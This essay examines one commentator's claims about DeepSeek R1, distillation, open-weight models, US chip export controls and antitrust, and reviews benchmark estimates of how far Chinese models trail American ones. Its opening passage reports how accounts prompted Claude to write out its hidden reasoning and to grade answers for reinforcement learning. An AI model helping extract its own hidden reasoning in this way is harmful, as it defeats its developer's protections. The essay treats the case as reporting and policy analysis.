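The dispute grew much larger in February 2026, when the American AI company Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract abilities from its model Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and only about 150,000 by DeepSeek. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer, which is a way to obtain reasoning that is otherwise hidden. Others had Claude grade answers so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. The accusation doesn't show how DeepSeek made R1, since it concerns a different company's model.

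Lambert thought 150,000 exchanges would make a negligible difference to DeepSeek's next flagship. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he estimated that the other two companies had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model meaningfully. The same assumption gives DeepSeek 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens. That may not be quite negligible, because *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that distilling R1 into another model takes about 4 billion tokens. DeepSeek's total may also be higher, since Anthropic could count only the exchanges it had detected.

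Epoch AI asked whether distillation could make up for having a tenth of a competitor's computing power. Its evidence included small models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the AIME mathematics contest, not far below R1's 79.8%, but the version with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. Epoch AI called the evidence patchy and guessed that distillation reduces a tenfold gap severalfold but does not close it.

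Lambert was more sceptical in a later essay, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*. He argued that another model's answers help most when a developer first moves into a new area. After that, the developer has to run reinforcement learning on its own model's attempts, which takes a lot of computing, and another model's answers can't replace those attempts. Distillation has contributed less to a model's performance as reinforcement learning has contributed more.

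Governments have taken firmer positions than the researchers. In September 2026, according to The Next Web, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. One US official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

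Chinese officials answered the complaint in talks in Chengdu in July by defending distillation as a standard technique, Reuters also reported. They said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitments. That month China's commerce ministry said that many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). Distillation is not illegal, as AsiaOne's report points out, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' outputs to build competitors.

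### Siegler's two uses of the allegation

Siegler first used the distillation allegation to discount DeepSeek's achievement. In early February he wrote that "it sounds like" DeepSeek had distilled R1 from OpenAI's models. About a week later he treated this as a fact and called it "less impressive than starting from scratch". Nothing he cited in between justified dropping the hedge. His judgement is reasonable if the allegation is true, and Wildeford and Bearman similarly argue in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that distillation makes Chinese abilities look more home-grown than they are. But they also concede that its effect is disputed, and distillation explains least about R1's most original part, its reinforcement learning.

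Siegler also responded to Lina Khan, who had written that AI developers should release enough information for smaller companies to build products without depending on the dominant firms' prices and access rules. "Competition and openness, not centralization, drive innovation," she concluded. Siegler thought this might be a good argument, but said DeepSeek undercut it because its breakthrough apparently came from a closed model.

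That answer works only if Khan meant that openness had produced R1, and even then it is partial, because DeepSeek also built on published research, including Google's work on mixture-of-experts models. But Khan was arguing about what developers ought to release. If the allegation is true, a smaller company wanted to build on a dominant firm's model and the firm's terms forbade it. OpenAI may have good reasons for those terms, but the terms are the kind of restriction Khan was complaining about.

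Siegler also doesn't mention R1's openness in his reply. Whatever DeepSeek took from OpenAI, it released R1's weights and described its methods, and other people used them. By September 2025 developers had downloaded R1 from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, 10.9 million times, and Sun told Scientific American that almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models might have drawn on it. This wide use supports Khan's claim better than anything about where R1 came from, though the support would be stronger if DeepSeek had released more. The European Open Source AI Index places DeepSeek's models in the middle of its ranking and rates them too closed for serious auditing.

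Siegler moved towards Khan's view within days. He called distillation less impressive, and in the same sentence wrote that DeepSeek had perhaps shown many people that "working more in the open is the way to go".

### Open models after R1

In February 2025, Siegler thought Meta had good reason to welcome R1 because it validated the company's decision to give away its Llama models. He assumed that most customers would rather use an open model from the United States than one from China. In his view, companies that sell access to their models would lose out, Anthropic more than OpenAI.

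In July 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward", a title that Siegler later put into the past tense for a post of his own. R1 supported Meta's open strategy but hurt its position, since Patel and colleagues already rated DeepSeek above Meta as a developer of open-weight models. Meta then backed away from the strategy. Epoch AI describes reports that Meta had discussed dropping its largest Llama 4 model for a closed one and would keep the weights of its next generation of models private. By April 2026 Meta apparently planned to offer open versions "eventually".

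Some Chinese companies moved toward open models. Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, released ERNIE 4.5 openly and cited DeepSeek as a reason. By January 2026 Siegler believed that DeepSeek had helped China take the lead in open models, especially once Zuckerberg had decided "to shoot Llama in the head". Siegler's assumption about customers' preferences had depended on an American company continuing to supply a good alternative.

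OpenAI could have become that supplier, but it kept its strongest models closed. It did release gpt-oss with open weights in August 2025, which fits Siegler's suggestion that R1 would push companies towards openness. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's committee on China, found that the United States still had no open-weight model that could compete on both price and performance.

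The same investigation provides the clearest evidence of who uses the Chinese models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) names Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, where they handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and thinks replacing one of them could take six months. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash has paid the models' developers.

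This supports Siegler's January 2026 view, with two qualifications. The lead belongs to several Chinese developers, and Airbnb's main example comes from Alibaba, not DeepSeek. Wide use also doesn't guarantee income, so China's lead in open models could hurt American sellers without earning the Chinese companies much money.

In these posts Siegler treats open weights almost entirely as a matter of price and competition. He comes closest to another consideration in *DeepSought*, where he says the rest of the world likes having cheaper and "more extensible" alternatives "just in case", which hints at a wish not to depend on a few American companies. He also asks in passing what DeepSeek's models censor. He doesn't discuss safety, although DeepSeek's paper warns that further training by outsiders could weaken a public model's protections. Nor does he discuss privacy, which can favour open models,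 even Chinese ones. The House committees accepted, for example, that Airbnb's use of American servers substantially reduces the risk of sending its customers' data directly to China.

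## China, export controls and American competition

American companies can now choose among several good Chinese models, although the US government has tried since 2022 to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China. On the morning of the crash, Siegler suggested that these export controls had backfired and "may have created a cauldron of innovation". Two weeks later he saw "a strong case" that they had led to DeepSeek's breakthroughs, because the company had to make better use of the chips it could get. He added that the ban "isn't really working".

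The first claim can be true without the second, because a chip shortage could have made DeepSeek more efficient and still left it further behind than it would have been with all the chips it wanted.

### How scarcity affected DeepSeek

The H800 chips that DeepSeek used for V3 and R1 calculate about as fast as Nvidia's H100 but exchange data with one another more slowly. Thousands of chips training one model have to share results constantly, so slow connections leave them waiting. DeepSeek's engineers reserved part of each chip to manage this traffic and limited how many machines handled each token. A company with H100s would have had less reason to do that work, so Siegler's claim looks right on this point.

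Other savings had less to do with the controls. Hetzner (2025) reports in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is 'AI's Sputnik moment'* that Aravind Srinivas, the founder of the AI search company Perplexity, praised DeepSeek for halving the computing it needed by storing numbers in 8 bits instead of 16. H100s can use the same format, and any developer would welcome the saving.

Siegler also thought the shortage had led DeepSeek to test reinforcement learning more seriously. But OpenAI, which had far more computing power, had already used it for o1, released four months before R1. Epoch AI accepts that a shortage pushes developers towards risky ideas that could save computing power, since a bigger company loses more when an experiment fails. But testing ideas also takes computing power, and most of the field's notable advances, including reasoning models, came from companies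 with plenty of it. The shortage probably affected which problems DeepSeek worked on more than how inventive it was.

### Whether the controls were working

DeepSeek could legally buy H800s until October 2023, when the US government banned their sale to China. Its parent, High-Flyer, had bought thousands of an older chip, the A100, before the first export controls. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to 50,000 chips, including some H100s, which US rules had barred from China since 2022. Their inclusion raises more doubt about whether all of that access was legal.

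R1 therefore mostly exposed a flaw in the first version of the rules, which let Nvidia sell a chip nearly as useful as the banned one. It was poor evidence about the tighter rules, since a ban on new sales doesn't take away chips a company already has. CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* is closer to Siegler's view and treats R1 as a sign of how fast China could innovate around the restrictions. R1 was not just one company's luck, since three other Chinese developers announced models at about the same time that they claimed could match o1.

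DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet Waves in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the embargo on advanced chips was. The long wait for V4 suggests that he meant it. *DeepSeek V4* (2026), from ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, cites reporting by the Beijing outlet 36Kr that DeepSeek had a serious training failure in mid-2025. Insiders blamed the delay partly on moving its training software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's Ascend chips, and partly on internal disagreements. DeepSeek also postponed adding image generation to the model because it lacked computing power and cash.

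DeepSeek still trained V4 on Nvidia chips. When it released the model, it said a shortage of high-end computing power limited how many requests the larger version, V4-Pro, could serve. It also said the price should fall once Huawei delivered more chips.

US policy only partly caused these troubles. According to ChinaTalk, DeepSeek faced more pressure than other Chinese developers to prove that Chinese chips were good enough, while its competitors relied on smuggled Nvidia chips or rented them abroad. In January 2026, Siegler mentioned training abroad as a way around the rules. So some companies got around the controls, but the controls still hurt DeepSeek, which couldn't or wouldn't do the same.

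Trivium China's *DeepSeek's latest model underwhelms* (2026) accepts half of Siegler's argument, that constraint drove DeepSeek's innovation, but adds that constraint also limits how far the company can go. V4 fits that description. With an input of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% as much computing per token as DeepSeek's previous model, according to figures quoted in Simon Willison's (2026) *DeepSeek V4*. Despite this gain in efficiency, DeepSeek didn't have enough chips to meet demand.

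The controls may backfire more seriously by helping Huawei. Siegler wrote in 2026 that China hoped restrictions would force its chip makers to catch up with Nvidia, as they had apparently forced DeepSeek to catch up with OpenAI. Feng (2026) reported in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* that Chinese chips were by then good enough for inference but struggled with training. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reports that Liang has since told investors that training on Chinese chips is a priority. DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its next flagship model on Huawei's Ascend chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). In December 2026 it published the software it uses to run V4.1 Flash, a smaller model, on Ascend chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production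 inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026).

Huawei's output is still small. It planned to ship 750,000 of its newest Ascend chips in 2026, which ChinaTalk equates to about one week of American production after adjusting for quality.

### Khan's case for more competition

Siegler also used the sanctions argument against Lina Khan. If American rules had forced DeepSeek to innovate, its success was weak evidence that American companies had grown lazy.

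Khan had called DeepSeek "the canary in the coal mine", a warning that an industry without enough competition becomes vulnerable to Chinese rivals. She argued that Google, Apple and Amazon had stayed dominant mainly by buying competitors and building barriers around their businesses, and that such companies rarely develop technology that might replace their own products. Google invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, but made little use of it until some of its researchers left for independent companies. Khan also cited Boeing, which the government treated as a national champion and allowed to buy its last American rival in 1997. She blamed that merger for much of Boeing's later safety problems.

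Siegler replied that most people would call the AI market "too competitive", since the giants were spending so much to beat each other that they risked angering investors. This answers a large part of Khan's argument. Companies that felt safe from competition would hardly have spent so much, and an American company had released a reasoning model first. But many of the start-ups depended on the giants for money and computing, as OpenAI did on Microsoft and Anthropic on Amazon. Fierce competition among the giants doesn't remove Khan's worry that newcomers would have to accept the giants' terms.

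Siegler also asked what stopped an American company from "challenging on the cheap", and answered that nothing did. No law prevented it, and some companies have tried. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* mentions the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, which released its first open-weight model, Inkling, in July 2026. But the House committees found that none of them could compete on both price and performance. One likely reason is that OpenAI and Google reserve their best models for services they control, which a strong free model would undercut. Khan made a similar point about companies protecting their existing products.

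Siegler answered in capitals that the Transformer was a case of the market working. Both agree that outsiders turned Google's invention into successful products, so the example can't settle their dispute over whether outsiders will keep getting that chance without antitrust enforcement.

Siegler's last reply concerned acquisitions. Founders and their investors often make their money by selling the company to a larger one. He argued that Khan had "effectively" blocked all such sales, so fewer people left safe jobs at big technology companies to start something new, which benefited those companies. The mechanism is plausible, but he gave no figures and overstated the case. He had himself noted that Khan failed to stop Meta from buying a virtual-reality fitness company, and his posts from 2024 described investors putting large sums into AI start-ups while she was in office. Even if her policy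 did discourage new companies, that would show only that she chose a poor way to increase competition, not that America already had enough.

The best argument on Khan's side comes from China. Brookings' *DeepSeek is not a good reason for Big Tech to become more powerful* (2025) points out that the Chinese government had favoured Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba with money and helpful policies, yet an offshoot of a hedge fund built R1. The article adds that Google's managers held back a chatbot its engineers had built more than two years before ChatGPT, possibly to protect its search business. It also proposes public support for start-ups and easier stock market listings, which would let founders cash out without selling to a giant. This partly answers Siegler's complaint that a listing was the only exit left and that regulation had helped close it.

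DeepSeek made its breakthrough as an outsider, but it didn't have enough money to stay among the leading AI developers. ChinaTalk says the company lost its lead over Chinese competitors partly because it didn't build a profitable business or find a large cloud company as a partner. Moonshot, which has since released a stronger model, has Alibaba's backing.

### Sputnik and other readings of DeepSeek

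Khan had opened her article with a remark by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" on 26 January 2025. She assumed that he wanted the government to flood private companies with capital, not to found another NASA. Siegler objected that many people in technology did want a more centralised public effort on AI infrastructure, including the power grid.

He also pointed out that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, had apparently used the Sputnik comparison a couple of weeks before Andreessen. Brunswick Review's *A Race for the World* supports this. In an interview before the R1 shock, Lehane said America "could be heading towards a Sputnik moment" and called for government and business to build infrastructure together. OpenAI stood to gain from such a programme, so the comparison was already part of a lobbying argument when Andreessen used it.

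Siegler's more literal reading is that Sputnik only sped America up and was "not a fundamental rethinking of everything". He is right about the timing, since the United States launched its first satellite less than four months after Sputnik. But within a year of Sputnik it had also created NASA and the military research agency now called DARPA, which was a substantial rethinking. The comparison is also weak because the Soviet Union reached orbit first, whereas DeepSeek matched a kind of model that OpenAI already had. RUSI's *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?* concludes that DeepSeek's models caused alarm but were not a turning point.

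Siegler thought European governments, among others, had found the story they wanted in DeepSeek. At the Paris summit in February 2025, France and the European Union promised to invest in AI and conceded that their earlier regulation had perhaps gone too far. He welcomed this but thought it "a bit opportunistic", because DeepSeek gave European leaders an excuse to soften their tone towards an American government that was threatening tariffs. Europe's worries about slow growth and gaps in innovation predated R1, and Lehane had already cited the EU's Draghi report on them in his interview.

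Siegler asked whether Europe was now going to win in AI. A year and a half later, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) left Europe out of the comparison in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, arguing that Europe had the money and talent but had shown no serious interest in competing.

China, like the start-ups and investors who welcomed DeepSeek, had its own interpretation of events, that the chip ban had failed. Siegler did not list himself among these interested parties, though he saw the crash as confirming his earlier warnings about AI spending.

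### How far behind China is

In January 2026, Siegler described China's place in the AI race as "the subject of much debate". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said the best Chinese work was still six months behind. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, called the idea that China lagged a "fairy tale". Some Chinese AI leaders, however, thought the gap might be growing. Siegler expected V4 to "clear this up a bit", though not entirely, because nobody knew which Nvidia chips China would be allowed to buy.

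V4 was evidence against Mensch's position. DeepSeek itself estimated that the model was three to six months behind the best American ones. In *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put the gap at about eight months and found V4 roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025.

CAISI's method treats models like students sitting the same exam. It assumes that the chance of a model solving a task depends only on the model's ability, θ, and the task's difficulty, δ:

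probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Fitting this formula to the results from many models and tasks gives each model one overall score. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best, scored 1260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were about 14 times V4's. The gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. On one mathematics test V4 got 97% and GPT-5.5 got 100%, but on a private software test that DeepSeek could not have prepared for, V4 got 44% and GPT-5.5 got 78%. But V4 cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven tests.

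Two stronger Chinese models followed, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) in June and Kimi K3 from Moonshot in July. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), and Clark (2026) reports results on hacking tasks from Britain's AI Security Institute in *Import AI 465*. For Kimi K3, scaling01 compared two general indexes, while Interconnects' *Kimi K3* and Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* gave broader judgements.

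| Chinese model | Basis of the estimate | Source | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro | nine benchmarks, some private | CAISI | about 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | similar benchmarks | CAISI | about 6 |
| GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro | hacking tasks | Clark | 4–7 |
| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index | scaling01 | 1.2–1.6 |
| Kimi K3 | Epoch Capabilities Index | scaling01 | 4.4–5.3 |
| Kimi K3 | overall judgement | Interconnects | perhaps 3–5 |
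| Kimi K3 | overall judgement | Mowshowitz | at least 4, probably about 6 |

The very small gap on the Artificial Analysis index is the outlier. scaling01 explains that this index gives heavy weight to short coding tasks and work by AI agents, whereas Epoch AI's index accounts for how difficult each test is. All these figures also count back to when an American model first reached the Chinese model's level. scaling01 estimated that Chinese developers would need longer, nearly nine months, to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in April 2026.

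Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) overstated China's progress. Kimi K3 did beat the leading American models at building web pages, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the newest leading models at hacking.

The gap looks even smaller in percentage terms. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year. The state-run newspaper's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3% in October. Such figures are hard to interpret because, when most models score near the top of a test, a few points can separate models of very different ability.

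The gap narrowed between April and July 2026 but may widen again. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it could reach nine months, and listed export controls among the pressures on Chinese developers. Hassabis's estimate of six months has held up better than Mensch's "fairy tale" remark, though Kimi K3 trailed by less than Hassabis's estimate implied.

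A gap of a few months does not show that the controls failed, because nobody knows how close China would have come with unlimited Nvidia chips. Epoch AI guessed in April that Chinese developers had kept pace because their disadvantage in computing had not grown much. It expected the controls and China's difficulty in making its own chips to keep the gap from closing much for two or three years.
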